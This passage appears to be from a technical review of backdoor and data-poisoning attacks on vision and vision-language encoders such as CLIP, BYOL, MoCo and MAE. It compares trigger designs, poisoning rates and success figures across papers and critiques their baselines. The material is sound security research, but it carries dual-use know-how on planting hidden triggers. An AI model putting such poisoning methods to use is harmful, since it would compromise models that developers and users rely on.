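Robustness to accidental mismatches between images and captions is useful for training on web data, but it is poor evidence of robustness to deliberate ones. "Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training", the paper that introduced SigLIP, reports that the sigmoid loss withstood corrupted training data better than the usual softmax loss. The data was corrupted by replacing images or texts with noise and by shuffling captions among images. Shuffled captions push the image encoder in many different directions, so their effects largely cancel, whereas an attacker's captions all push it in the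 same direction.

Chen, Gui and colleagues came closest to comparing the two losses when they fine-tuned pretrained CLIP and SigLIP models on poisoned pairs. The backdoor succeeded on 100.0% of triggered images with CLIP and 99.0% with SigLIP, so SigLIP is clearly not immune. A CLIP model that they trained from scratch reached 93.1%, although it classified only 16.2% of clean images correctly. These results don't establish which loss is more vulnerable, because the two pretrained models started from different weights and their success rates are both too close to 100% for a real difference to show.

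Even a large difference in attack success between training losses would need careful interpretation. In *Perturb and Recover*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2024) poisoned two pretrained CLIP models in the same way, one with a convolutional image encoder and one with a vision transformer. When the trigger was faint random noise over the whole picture, the attack succeeded 99.4% of the time on the convolutional model and 50.9% on the transformer. With faint coloured stripes, the rates were 95.6% and 99.8%. The loss was the same throughout, so the choice of network and trigger alone can produce a gap of nearly 50 points and change which model is more vulnerable.

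Models that generate captions learn from the same pairs through the next-token loss, with the image as context for every prediction. As in CLIP, training treats a false caption as the correct answer. But the caption trains the image encoder less evenly than in CLIP, because the model can predict much of a caption from the preceding words. After "a man playing", the model needs the image to predict "basketball", but it hardly needs it to predict the words "in a".

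Captioning models can acquire backdoors. *Concept-Guided Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models* (2025) reports success rates of 70.9% to 94.7% on the captioning model BLIP-2 with a patch as the trigger, and 100% with a pattern blended into the whole image. Most such experiments poison a late stage of training. *BackdoorVLM* (2025) poisons up to 5% of the fine-tuning data and keeps the image encoder frozen. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) plants its backdoors by fine-tuning an adapter, a small added module, on 3,000 examples. When the image encoder is frozen, the poison can only teach the rest of the model to react to features the encoder already represents, so the result does not show what the encoder would have learned from poisoned pretraining data.

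No one appears to have trained models with the contrastive, sigmoid and captioning losses on the same poisoned dataset and compared how well the attack works. *Effective Backdoor Mitigation Depends on the Pre-training Objective* varies the pretraining objective of poisoned image–text models, but it studies whether the models can be repaired afterwards. Isolating the effect of the loss would require training every model from scratch with the same image encoder, trigger and image–text pairs. The poisoning rate would also have to stay near Carlini and Terzis's 0.01%, where about half the attacks fail, so that a difference between losses could show.

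## Poisoned images in training that matches augmented views

An attacker who can supply only images cannot name a target class in a caption, but he still controls what each image contains. Training that matches augmented views can give things that appear in the same image similar representations. To make the model associate a trigger, such as a coloured patch, with Rottweilers, the attacker has to put both in the same image. He can paste the patch onto ordinary pictures of Rottweilers. He can replace the patch with a pattern spread widely enough across the image to survive cropping and colour changes. Or he can arrange the image so that one random crop tends to contain the trigger and another the dog.

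### A patch that appears only with its class

Saha, Tejankar and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, tried the simplest version of the attack. They used ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes and about 1,300 training pictures in each, and pasted a small coloured square at a random place on half the pictures of one class. This poisoned about 650 pictures, or 0.5% of the dataset, all of which show the target class.

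Saha and colleagues suggest that the attack works because the patch is rigid. The patch hardly changes from one crop to the next, while the dog's appearance does, so the encoder can match two views easily by learning to detect the patch. Because the patch occurs only on Rottweilers, the encoder also learns to treat it as part of a Rottweiler's appearance. At test time, the encoder places an image of a goose with the patch among images of dogs.

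In one study, researchers trained encoders with six objectives on the same poisoned files, one of the few direct tests of same-data transfer. Three of the objectives, BYOL, MoCo v2 (an improved MoCo) and MSF, match views. MSF pulls a view towards the other view of the same picture and towards that view's nearest neighbours among other pictures. The remaining three were MAE and two older methods, Jigsaw and RotNet. A Jigsaw model predicts how shuffled tiles of a picture fit together, and a RotNet model predicts how far a picture has been rotated.

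Saha and colleagues tested ten pairs of target class and patch. For each pair, they pasted the patch onto every validation picture and counted the false positives, which are pictures of other classes that the classifier assigned to the target class. The validation set has 5,000 pictures, 50 per class, so at most 4,950 can be false positives. The table gives the mean count over the ten pairs, with its share of the 4,950 in brackets. The classifiers used 1% of the labels.

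| Objective | Encoder trained on clean data | Encoder trained on poisoned data | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| BYOL | 15 (0.3%) | 1,442 (29.1%) | 28.8 |
| MSF | 13 (0.3%) | 830 (16.8%) | 16.5 |
| MoCo v2 | 23 (0.5%) | 461 (9.3%) | 8.9 |
| MAE | 13 (0.3%) | 82 (1.7%) | 1.4 |
| RotNet | 49 (1.0%) | 63 (1.3%) | 0.3 |
| Jigsaw | 47 (1.0%) | 58 (1.2%) | 0.2 |

On average, the three view-matching objectives acquired the backdoor and the other three hardly did, but the results varied widely by target. BYOL's false positives ranged from 289 with vacuum cleaners as the target to 3,682 with gas masks. With tabby cats, MoCo v2 had 1,480 false positives and MSF only 35, while with ambulances MoCo v2 had 103 and MSF 2,520. Someone who had tested only tabby cats would have thought MSF nearly immune. MAE had more false positives than MoCo v2 for ambulances and gas masks, but not for the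 other eight targets. Among the three view-matching objectives, the only consistent ordering was that BYOL had more false positives than MoCo v2 for all ten targets.

The measured damage also depends on how many labels are used to train the linear classifier. When Saha and colleagues used 10% of the labels instead of a smaller share, the mean counts rose to 1,872 for BYOL, 1,491 for MSF and 606 for MoCo v2. With geese as the target, the count for MSF rose from 607 to 3,379 with the same encoder, so most of the damage had not shown up in the classifier trained on fewer labels.

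MAE's low count is hard to interpret because its setup differed from that of the view-matching methods. For those methods, Saha and colleagues trained a small convolutional network, ResNet-18, for 200 epochs and then froze it. For MAE, they trained a vision transformer for 800 epochs and fine-tuned the whole model, because MAE did badly with a linear classifier on so few labels. They say the low count might come from the lack of view matching or from the fine-tuning. The different network or longer training could also explain it. A fairer comparison would train BYOL with the same transformer and fine-tune it in the same way. The experiment also tested only one fixed poison, and a trigger redesigned for MAE might work better.

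Jigsaw and RotNet learned poor representations. Their classifiers reached only about 20% accuracy on clean pictures, against 50% to 62% for the view-matching methods. An encoder that can barely recognise a Rottweiler has no clear representation of one to associate with a trigger. But with 10% of the labels, their accuracy rose to between 35% and 41% and false positives still stayed at the level of clean encoders, so poor representations alone probably don't explain the attack's failure. Poisoning did lower RotNet's accuracy on patched pictures, from 34.6% after clean training to 26.6%, but it did not push those pictures toward the target class.

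### Why the patch has to be in both views

A random crop sometimes cuts the patch out of one view and leaves it in the other, so the loss pulls a patched view towards an unpatched Rottweiler. Saha and colleagues tested whether these cases explain the backdoor by training MoCo v2 with the poisoned picture fed to one branch of the network and the clean original to the other. The mean count fell from 461 to 52, or 1.1% of the 4,950 pictures, compared with 23 for a clean encoder. They then added randomly chosen pictures with the patch in both views, so that learning the patch would help reduce the loss, and the count was 47.

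A likely explanation is that both views in this control still show the dog. The loss compares "dog with patch" to "dog", and the encoder can match them by ignoring the patch. When both views contain the patch, detecting it helps the encoder match them.

Two other results support this account. Li, Pang and colleagues (2022), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning*, repeated the patch attack on CIFAR-10, a dataset of 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes. With the patch at random positions, the attack succeeded on 33% to 53% of triggered pictures, depending on the objective. With the patch fixed in a corner, where crops often remove it, the rate fell to about 11%, close to the 10% expected by chance. Saha and colleagues also put the patch on 5% of ImageNet-100 without regard to class, so the model didn't learn to associate it with any one class. Accuracy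 on patched pictures fell by only about 5 percentage points, roughly as much as in the targeted attack, even though they poisoned ten times as many pictures as usual.

The attack needs far more poison than the one on CLIP. With MoCo v2, poisoning every picture of the target class (1% of the data) gave 1,683 false positives, or 34%, while poisoning 0.05% had almost no effect. The number of poisoned pictures also seems to predict success less well here than in Carlini and Terzis's experiments. When Saha and colleagues moved to the full 1,000-class ImageNet and again poisoned every Rottweiler picture, they used about 1,300 pictures as before, now 0.1% of the data. This gave 1,013 false positives out of roughly 50,000 validation pictures, or 2%. Part of the drop comes from the finer classes. The encoder had moved many patched pictures close to the target class, but the classifier had more breeds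 to choose from and labelled them as Dobermans, schipperkes and other dogs. The 2% is also for a single target class, whereas the 34% is an average over ten.

### A trigger that augmentation leaves in place

If the trigger has to be in both views, a patch is a poor choice, because cropping can remove it. Li and colleagues' CTRL attack instead uses a trigger that covers the whole picture. The attack slightly strengthens certain frequencies in the colour channels, which adds a faint repeating pattern that people don't notice and that any crop still contains. As in Saha and colleagues' attack, the poisoned pictures all show the target class. *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (2023) calls this kind of attack "symmetric alignment", since both views carry the trigger.

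Li and colleagues explain the attack with a short calculation. Let $x$ be a clean picture of the target class, $r$ the trigger and $x_*$ the poisoned picture. Suppose that the encoder $f$ mixes the two linearly, with a weight $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 for the trigger:

$$f(x_*)=(1-\alpha)f(x)+\alpha f(r)$$

The same holds for a second view $x_*^+$, with $x^+$ and $r^+$ in place of $x$ and $r$. Multiplying the two expressions out gives

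$$f(x_*)^\top f(x_*^+)=\underbrace{(1-\alpha)^2 f(x)^\top f(x^+)}_{\text{clean}}+\underbrace{\alpha^2 f(r)^\top f(r^+)}_{\text{trigger}}+\underbrace{\alpha(1-\alpha)\big[f(x)^\top f(r^+)+f(r)^\top f(x^+)\big]}_{\text{cross}}$$

Training increases the left-hand side. The clean term grows when the encoder matches two views of the dog, and the trigger term grows when it matches two copies of the pattern. The cross term grows only when the encoder places the pattern's representation near the dog's.

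If $\alpha=0.3$, the clean term has a weight of 0.49, the trigger term 0.09, and each of the two products in the cross term 0.21. If the encoder already matches the dog and the pattern perfectly across views, the total is $0.49+0.09+0.42c=0.58+0.42c$, where $c$ is the similarity between the dog and the pattern. The total is 0.58 when their representations are at right angles ($c=0$), and training has to raise $c$ to about 0.88 for the total to reach 0.95.

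If the pattern is put on a goose, and clean geese and Rottweilers are at right angles, the triggered goose has a similarity of $0.3\times0.88\approx0.26$ to Rottweilers, compared with 0 for a clean goose. But its similarity to other geese is still 0.7, so a sensible classifier would call it a goose. In this model, the triggered goose is more similar to Rottweilers than to geese only when the trigger's weight at test time exceeds about 0.53. This fits the experiments of Li and colleagues, who made the trigger twice as strong in the test pictures as in the training pictures. On CIFAR-10 with SimCLR, the attack's success rate rose from 36% when the trigger was equally strong in both to 99% when it was five times as strong in the test pictures. An attacker can strengthen the trigger at test time because only the training pictures have to escape notice during data collection.

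Li and colleagues assume in this calculation that the encoder mixes pictures and triggers linearly, that it matches poisoned views almost perfectly, and that augmentation does not change the trigger's vector. They also assume that the vectors of unrelated pictures are nearly at right angles, as they would be if the encoder spread them evenly over a high-dimensional sphere.

The derivation also treats $f(x)$, $f(r)$ and $f(x_*)$ as if all three had length 1, but a weighted average of two different unit vectors is always shorter than that. With $\alpha=0.3$ and a right angle between the dog and the pattern, the average has length $\sqrt{0.58}\approx0.76$. Cosine similarity rescales vectors to length 1 before comparing them, so if both views contain the dog and the pattern in the same proportions, their similarity is exactly 1 before the encoder has moved the pattern anywhere. Assuming both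 linear mixing and unit length therefore comes close to assuming the conclusion.

The argument can still hold with random crops, because they change the proportions of dog and pattern between views. Suppose the pattern has a weight of 0.3 in one view and 0.6 in the other. The rescaled similarity is about 0.84 when the dog and the pattern are at right angles ($c$ is 0), 0.94 when $c$ is 0.5, and 1 when $c$ is 1, so moving the pattern towards the dog again lowers the loss. The conclusion may well be right, but it depends more on the differences between views than the original derivation suggests.

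Li and colleagues also measured the effect directly by finding each triggered picture's 100 nearest neighbours among augmented clean pictures and calculating what share belonged to the target class. As they strengthened the trigger in both training and testing, this share rose from 0 to 100% and then fell back to 0. The attack's success rate also rose and fell, at slightly higher trigger strengths. Their theory predicts such a peak, because an overwhelming trigger leaves too little of the target-class object in the poisoned pictures. In a supervised model the success rate stayed near 100%, because the model learns to associate the trigger with the label however strong the trigger is.

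With 1% of the training images poisoned, CTRL succeeded on CIFAR-10 in 85.3% of cases with SimCLR, 74.9% with SimSiam and 61.9% with BYOL, compared with 10% to 12% for clean encoders. On CIFAR-100, SimSiam was the most vulnerable at 83.9%. On ImageNet-100, with images shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, the rates were 20.4% for SimCLR, 37.9% for BYOL and 39.2% for SimSiam. SimCLR, the most vulnerable of the three objectives on CIFAR-10, was the least vulnerable on ImageNet-100.

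The mechanism also works on objectives that sort pictures into groups during training. In *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering*, Zhou, Zhuo and colleagues (2026) used persistent triggers against models that match views and assign each picture to a cluster. The poisoned models clustered clean pictures much as before but put triggered ones into the wrong clusters. The strength of this effect varied with the dataset.

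### Crops that separate the trigger from the class

The third approach exploits random cropping instead of trying to make the poison withstand it. *PoisonedEncoder* (2022) introduced it for targeted poisoning, which needs no trigger. The attacker joins the photograph he wants misclassified to a picture of the desired class, side by side or one above the other. When one crop falls on the photograph and the other on the picture beside or above it, the loss pulls their vectors together. The combined image plays the same role as an image–caption pair in CLIP, except that the pair forms only when the random crops happen to land on different pictures.

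*CorruptEncoder* (2022) adapts the idea to backdoors. The attacker places an object of the target class and a trigger at separate spots on an unrelated background. The attack works better the more often one crop contains only the object and the other only the trigger. For crops of size $s$, with $p_1(s)$ and $p_2(s)$ the chances of these two events and $S$ the largest crop size, the layout should maximise

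$$p=\frac1S\int_0^S p_1(s)\,p_2(s)\,ds$$

Saha and colleagues' attack failed when only one view had the trigger, but that control doesn't rule out CorruptEncoder. Both views in the control contained the dog, so the encoder could match them while ignoring the trigger. In a CorruptEncoder image, the two crops may share only background. Ignoring the trigger doesn't help match those crops, so the encoder has to give the trigger and the object similar representations.

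Noisy Alignment, the attack that Chen, Gui and colleagues also adapted to CLIP, goes one step further. It puts the trigger on a picture of something else, say a panda, and joins that picture to one of the target class. The idea is that a triggered panda often remains a panda to the encoder, because the animal contributes more to the vector than the trigger. Let $u$ be the unit vector of a target-class picture and $v$ the vector of the triggered panda. Splitting $v$ into a part along $u$, of length $a$, and a remainder $v_\perp$ at right angles to it gives

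$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{a}{\sqrt{a^2+\|v_\perp\|^2}}$$

Training can raise this similarity by increasing $a$ or by shrinking the remainder, which contains the panda's own features. For example, if $a=0.5$ and the remainder has length 1, the similarity is 0.45. Halving the remainder alone raises it to 0.71. An encoder trained to match triggered pictures of many different things to the target class learns to discard whatever else is in a picture that has the trigger. Unrelated pictures also helped in the CLIP experiment, perhaps for the same reason.

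On ImageNet-100 with about 650 poisoned images, Noisy Alignment reached success rates of 64.8% on SimCLR, 71.4% on BYOL, 84.8% on MoCo v2 and 97.1% on SimSiam. Chen, Gui and colleagues confirmed that the attack depends on crops. When they removed cropping, its success fell from 82.3% to 0.9%, but accuracy on clean images also fell, from 66.1% to 36.1%. The attack therefore uses an augmentation that the victim can hardly give up. It is also the most conspicuous of these attacks, because anyone who looked through the data would see images glued together.

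### A trigger optimised against a simulated victim

The attacks described so far use triggers designed by hand. In *Backdoor Contrastive Learning via Bi-level Trigger Optimization*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024) train a second network to generate them. Their attack, BLTO, alternates between two steps. The inner step trains a stand-in encoder on poisoned data with the usual augmentations. The outer step adjusts the trigger network so that the stand-in encoder places triggered images closer to the target class. After many rounds, this produces a trigger that keeps working while an encoder trains on it.

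Sun and colleagues designed their triggers using SimSiam as the surrogate model, and the same triggers also worked against two other view-matching objectives, SimCLR and BYOL. With a 1% poisoning budget, the attack succeeded in 84.6% to 94.8% of cases across the three methods on CIFAR-10 and in over 96% on ImageNet-100.

Chen, Gui and colleagues measured a baseline that makes the CIFAR-10 results look much weaker. They added BLTO's triggers to pictures and found that encoders trained without poison already put 80% to 90% of them into the target class. After they corrected for this, the attack's success rate fell from about 99% to between 9% and 18%, depending on the objective. BLTO's trigger makes each picture resemble the target class, so it works largely as an adversarial input, and the poisoned training adds little. On ImageNet-100 the correction was smaller and left a success rate of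 between 23% and 47%.

Sun and colleagues list success rates of about 10% for unpoisoned encoders on CIFAR-10, so the two papers disagree. But they give one unpoisoned figure for all three attacks they compare, which suggests that they didn't measure it with BLTO's own trigger. If so, the trigger alone may cause most of the success they attribute to the poison on CIFAR-10. Noisy Alignment doesn't have this problem, since Chen, Gui and colleagues found rates of 8% to 9% on clean CIFAR-10 encoders.

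### Six attacks on four objectives

Most of these papers compare a new attack with older ones under settings that the new attack's designers chose. Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking*, ran six attacks in a single framework to test whether a dataset's owner could plant a backdoor as a watermark and later prove that someone had trained on the data. They poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10 with trucks as the target class and trained ResNet-18 encoders for 600 epochs with SimCLR, MoCo v2, BYOL and SimSiam.

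BLTO succeeded in 90.8% to 92.8% of cases on all four objectives, and Noisy Alignment in more than 88%. CTRL reached 97.9% on SimCLR, 93.2% on SimSiam and about 66% on BYOL, but stayed at the chance level of 10% on MoCo v2. The success rate of Saha and colleagues' patch ranged from about 13% on MoCo v2 to 39% on BYOL. *PoisonedEncoder* and *CorruptEncoder* never rose above chance on any objective.

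On ImageNet-100, CTRL and the patch attack also fell to roughly chance, while BLTO lost about ten points. Noisy Alignment stayed close to 100% on three objectives and at about 85% on MoCo v2. It therefore appears to transfer best within the view-matching family. BLTO's CIFAR-10 figures call for caution because its trigger may score nearly as well on a clean encoder.

Dai and colleagues attribute the two complete failures to the presence of the target class in the pretraining data. They argue that both attacks assume the class is absent, so that the encoder learns about it only from the poison. CIFAR-10 contains 5,000 pictures of trucks, and the clean ones interfere with the false association. This explanation is plausible and resembles what Yang, He and colleagues saw in CLIP, where pictures of people were common and weakened an attack on the class "person".

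However, it can't be the whole explanation. Noisy Alignment relies on the same crops and succeeded with the same trucks in the data. Chen, Gui and colleagues also pretrained and tested encoders on the same ImageNet-100 classes, and an improved version of CorruptEncoder still reached 20.4% on BYOL and 55.1% on MoCo v2. In their experiments, the attack often peaked at 60% to 80% within the first 50 to 100 epochs and then declined. Dai and colleagues trained for much longer and on much smaller images. They didn't repeat the two attacks with trucks removed from the data, which would have tested their explanation directly.

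Another, simpler reason for PoisonedEncoder's failure is that it targets particular photographs, while Dai and colleagues tested whether a trigger works on any picture. Li and colleagues had earlier found chance-level results for the attack and attributed them to the same mismatch. The result shows that PoisonedEncoder doesn't produce a general backdoor, but it provides little evidence about whether the attack can make an encoder misread a chosen photograph.

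### Why results for the same attack differ

CTRL's results on CIFAR-10 show how much depends on the experimenter. The table gives the success rates that four research groups measured.

| Experiment | SimCLR | BYOL | SimSiam | MoCo v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 85.3% | 61.9% | 74.9% | not tested |
| Sun and colleagues | 32.2% | 23.9% | 34.8% | not tested |
| Chen, Gui and colleagues, with blur | 22.0% | 13.4% | 13.4% | 11.2% |
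| Chen, Gui and colleagues, without blur | 81.1% | 67.9% | 68.5% | 40.1% |
| Dai and colleagues | 97.9% | about 66% | 93.2% | about 10% |

Blur is the best-supported explanation for these differences. Many view-matching recipes blur some of the views at random, which weakens fine repeating patterns such as CTRL's. Li and colleagues left blur out of their augmentations. When Sun and colleagues added it to SimSiam training on ImageNet-100 and kept the objective and everything else the same, CTRL's success rate fell from 35.6% to 1.0%. BLTO's hardly changed, going from 98.6% to 99.1%.

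Blur may also explain why CTRL failed on MoCo v2 in Dai and colleagues' experiment, if they used each method's standard recipe, because MoCo v2's includes blur. They suggest instead that MoCo v2's slowly updated second network makes it less sensitive to fixed patterns, but CTRL reached 66% on BYOL, which also has such a network. Chen, Gui and colleagues got 40.1% on MoCo v2 after removing blur, so its objective isn't immune.

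Blur doesn't explain all the differences, since SimCLR and MoCo v2 still differ by 41 points without it in Chen, Gui and colleagues' results. It also doesn't explain Sun and colleagues' low figures, because they followed Li and colleagues' augmentations. Sun and colleagues may have used a weaker trigger at test time. Without strengthening the trigger, Li and colleagues got 36% on SimCLR in one experiment, close to Sun and colleagues' 32.2%, but 67.3% in another. Results also depend on the network. With SimCLR, Li and colleagues measured 85.3% on ResNet-18 and 38.3% on ShuffleNet-V2, a smaller convolutional network. That 47-point gap is as large as most gaps between objectives.

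Negatives could account for some of the remaining difference. Sun and colleagues point out that view-matching objectives also keep the vectors of different pictures apart, which hinders an attacker trying to bring all the poisoned pictures close together. This effect should be larger when more poisoned pictures serve as negatives for one another. In Saha and colleagues' MoCo v2 runs, the queue held 65,536 vectors, about half the dataset, so it contained about 330 poisoned pictures at any time. If the encoder gave all poisoned pictures the same vector, each matching pair would score no higher than those 330 negatives, and its loss would be at least $\ln 331\approx5.8$. In Li and colleagues' SimCLR runs, with batches of 512 and 1% poison, each poisoned view had only about 10 poisoned negatives, so the minimum would be $\ln 11\approx2.4$. BYOL and SimSiam don't use negatives.

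On this account, MoCo v2 should resist a shared trigger best, as it did in Dai and colleagues' experiment, and BYOL should be more vulnerable, as it was for all ten of Saha and colleagues' pairs. But SimCLR also uses negatives, and it was the most vulnerable to CTRL on CIFAR-10 in three of the four groups' results. Chen, Gui and colleagues also found the opposite order for the patch attack on CIFAR-10, with 67.6% on MoCo v2 and 40.1% on BYOL. (They used 2,500 poisoned images, 5% of CIFAR-10 and ten times the ratio printed in the paper.) Changing only the length of MoCo v2's queue could settle the matter, but none of these papers does this.

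Dai and colleagues attribute the failures on ImageNet-100 to image size. This is convincing for the patch attack, because they kept the patch the same size while the images grew from 32 to 224 pixels across. Saha and colleagues' patch covered about 5% of a 224-pixel image, and with a patch that large, Chen, Gui and colleagues got between 33.9% and 70.2% on ImageNet-100. Size is a weaker explanation for CTRL, because Sun and colleagues could make that attack work or fail by changing only the blur.

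These comparisons of four objectives also leave out DINO, whose teacher network receives only large crops. A crop that covers more than half of a composite picture can't fit inside one of its two halves, so the teacher's crops would often contain both the trigger and the target class. This could weaken Noisy Alignment or only slow it down. Large crops could also help a trigger that covers the whole picture.

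No one tested these attacks at the scale of web data. The largest dataset in these experiments was ImageNet, with 1.3 million pictures, and in most of the successful attacks the attacker controlled between 0.5% and 1% of the data. He, Fan and colleagues used 940 million Instagram pictures for MoCo, and 0.5% of that collection would be 4.7 million pictures.

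## Masked reconstruction and prediction of hidden parts

View-matching models can acquire a backdoor when poisoned pictures contain both the trigger and the target class. Saha and colleagues suspected that the matching itself was responsible, and their patch hardly worked on MAE. Their reasoning can be put as an argument that masked models are safe:

1. The backdoor forms because the loss pulls two views of a poisoned picture together.
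2. Masked models do not pull two views together.
3. Therefore poisoned pictures do not give masked models a backdoor.

A developer cannot avoid all poisoning attacks by choosing a masked objective. In *Backdoor Attacks in the Supply Chain of Masked Image Modeling*, Shen, He and colleagues (2022) poisoned MAE's pretraining data and reached success rates near 99%. They succeeded only after a single-patch poison had nearly failed, so masked models may still resist some poisons that work on view-matching models.

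### One patch and nine patches

Shen and colleagues pretrained two masked models from scratch, MAE and CAE (context autoencoder). CAE hides 50% of each picture, compared with 75% for MAE, and predicts visual tokens, the codes that a separately trained network assigns to the hidden parts. To save computing time, the researchers used only 20 ImageNet classes, or about 26,000 pictures.

The attacker pasted a coloured square 50 pixels wide onto 224-pixel-wide pictures of aeroplanes. In one version of the attack, the square appeared once at a random place, as in Saha and colleagues' experiment, and in the other it appeared nine times across the picture. Shen and colleagues then trained a linear classifier on clean pictures from each of several datasets, including STL-10, which shares nine of its ten classes with CIFAR-10. The table gives the attack success rate, with the rate for a clean encoder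 in brackets.

| Model and trigger | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE, one patch | 53.0% (50.2%) | 28.9% (15.1%) | 19.8% (4.3%) |
| MAE, nine patches | 98.9% (57.0%) | 97.7% (17.5%) | 19.4% (1.8%) |
| CAE, one patch | 26.6% (28.3%) | 12.5% (11.7%) | 8.6% (6.1%) |
| CAE, nine patches | 52.0% (34.5%) | 15.7% (12.5%) | 14.1% (9.0%) |

With one patch, MAE's attack success rate on CIFAR-10 is 53.0%, which is less than 3 points above the baseline because a clean MAE already classifies half of the triggered images as aeroplanes. On STL-10 the rate rises by about 14 points, too much to be explained by sampling error on 8,000 test images. Nine patches raise MAE's rate to almost 100% on both datasets but raise CAE's much less. On CIFAR-100, nine patches do no better than one, but these results are hard to interpret because CIFAR-100 has no aeroplane class.

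The baseline for nine patches is doubtful. Shen and colleagues list the same baselines for nine patches as for a single patch in the centre: 57.04% on CIFAR-10, 17.51% on STL-10 and 8.10% on the 20 ImageNet classes. Two such different triggers are unlikely to match to two decimal places on three datasets, so they probably used one measurement for both. Nine squares cover about 45% of the picture, compared with 5% for one. If the measurement used one square, a clean encoder might put many more nine-patch pictures among the aeroplanes than the table shows, and less of the attack's success would be due to the poison.

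Shen and colleagues report poisoning 4.5% of the data for the nine-patch attack, which is roughly 1,200 files, or 90% of the aeroplane pictures. Saha and colleagues' earlier attack poisoned 0.5%, or 650 files. The nine-patch attack still reached 95.8% on STL-10 with 1.5% of the data poisoned, about 390 pictures.

The small pretraining set is a more serious limitation. The clean MAE encoders classified only 63% to 66% of STL-10 pictures correctly, while the public MAE, pretrained on ImageNet, classified 95% correctly. A better encoder might be easier to attack if it represented aeroplanes more distinctly and gave the trigger a clearer class to attach to, or harder to attack if it depended less on coarse coloured patterns, and this experiment can't distinguish between the two possibilities.

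Saha and colleagues found a low count for MAE, but fine-tuning the whole model might have erased the backdoor. Shen and colleagues' single-patch result removes that doubt, because they trained only a classification layer and the patch was still weak. When they tested on the 20 pretraining classes, it succeeded in 21.4% of cases, against a baseline of 9.9%. MoCo v2 reached 34% when Saha and colleagues poisoned every picture of the target class, even though its classifier had 100 possible classes. So MAE does seem to resist a single patch better, although the two experiments also used different networks.

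### Patterns that fail

The nine-patch attack also depends heavily on what the patch looks like. Shen and colleagues compared a plain white square with three coloured ones, each made by enlarging a random 4-by-4 grid of colours. The MAE results are below, again with the clean encoder's rate in brackets.

| Trigger | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | 20 ImageNet classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured pattern A | 98.9% (57.0%) | 97.7% (17.5%) | 61.0% (8.1%) |
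| Coloured pattern B | 62.0% (53.8%) | 98.1% (16.3%) | 70.8% (6.6%) |
| Coloured pattern C | 0.0% (57.6%) | 62.7% (19.1%) | 0.0% (8.0%) |
| White | 26.5% (34.8%) | 7.2% (13.4%) | 1.9% (6.3%) |

The white square made the target class less likely on all three datasets, possibly because white areas also appear in images other than the poisoned aeroplanes. The 20 classes include envelopes, pillows and Maltese dogs. Shen and colleagues suggest that training without labels makes it hard for a model to connect a trigger directly to a class, but this applies equally to the coloured patterns that worked.

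Pattern C gave a stranger result on CIFAR-10. The clean encoder's classifier labelled 57.6% of the triggered pictures as aeroplanes, while the poisoned encoder's labelled none that way, presumably not even those that showed aeroplanes. Poisoning clearly changed how the encoder treated the trigger, but not in the attacker's favour. The same pattern succeeded 62.7% of the time on STL-10, whose classes are nearly the same.

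One explanation is that the poisoned encoder gives all pictures with the trigger similar vectors. The linear classifier then tends to assign the whole cluster to one class, so a small shift in its boundary can turn a success rate near 100% into one near 0%. Shen and colleagues plotted the encoder's vectors for an attack that worked and found that triggered pictures clustered together, close to the target class. If this explanation is right, the success rate is a poor measure of how strongly the model has learned the trigger. The distance between triggered pictures and the target class would be more informative, as would repeated pretraining runs, but Shen and colleagues give only one figure for each setting.

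### Does masking hide the trigger?

Shen and colleagues attribute the weakness of a single patch to MAE's masking. MAE hides 75% of each image during training, so they argue that a single trigger is often hidden, and that using nine copies makes it more likely that one stays visible.

MAE cuts a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 squares and removes 147 of them. A trigger that filled exactly one square would be visible a quarter of the time. With nine such triggers, the chance of seeing at least one is

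$$1-0.75^9\approx0.92$$

so on these assumptions the explanation looks good. But the squares are 16 pixels wide and the trigger is 50, so wherever it falls, it touches at least 4 by 4 squares. The chance that the mask removes all sixteen is only about

$$0.75^{16}\approx0.01$$

and some part of a single trigger is visible in about 99% of training passes. One could object that a sliver at the edge is no use to the encoder. At least four squares lie wholly inside the trigger, though, and the chance of seeing one or more of those is $1-0.75^4\approx0.68$. The mask practically never leaves a whole trigger visible, whether the picture contains one or nine.

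Two of Shen and colleagues' own results also count against the explanation. They tried nine smaller triggers, each 30 pixels wide. Together these touch at least 36 squares, so the mask almost never hides them all, but the attack succeeded only 25.6% of the time on STL-10, slightly less than with one large patch. CAE, too, hides only half of each picture. If hidden triggers were the obstacle, CAE should have been easier to poison than MAE, and it was much harder. (CAE also predicts tokens instead of pixels and trained for half as many epochs, so this comparison is less clean.)

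Masking may still partly explain the result. The encoder sees, on average, four of the sixteen squares that a single trigger touches, and it may need to see more of the trigger at once. Nine large triggers touch around three quarters of the picture, so most of the visible squares contain some of the pattern. Training MAE on the same poisoned files with different masking ratios would test this, but Shen and colleagues used 75% in all the pretraining experiments.

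Another experiment compared results with and without masking when the attacker tampered with a finished MAE encoder instead of its data. On STL-10, the attack succeeded 99.2% of the time without masking and 0.0% with it. Accuracy on clean pictures also fell from 94.6% to 47.0%, which means the masked version of the attack mostly broke the encoder, so the result is little evidence that masking protects the model.

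### What a trigger is worth to a reconstruction loss

If masking doesn't hide the trigger, we need another account of why one patch fails and nine succeed. It helps to ask how much a visible trigger lowers the loss. Under squared error, the best guess for a hidden square $x_p$ is its average value given what the model can see. Let $V$ be the ordinary visible content and let $T$ record whether a trigger is visible. Taking the trigger into account lowers the expected error by

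$$\mathbb E\,\big\|\mathbb E[x_p\mid V,T]-\mathbb E[x_p\mid V]\big\|^2$$

which is zero only if the trigger adds nothing to what the rest of the picture already tells the model.

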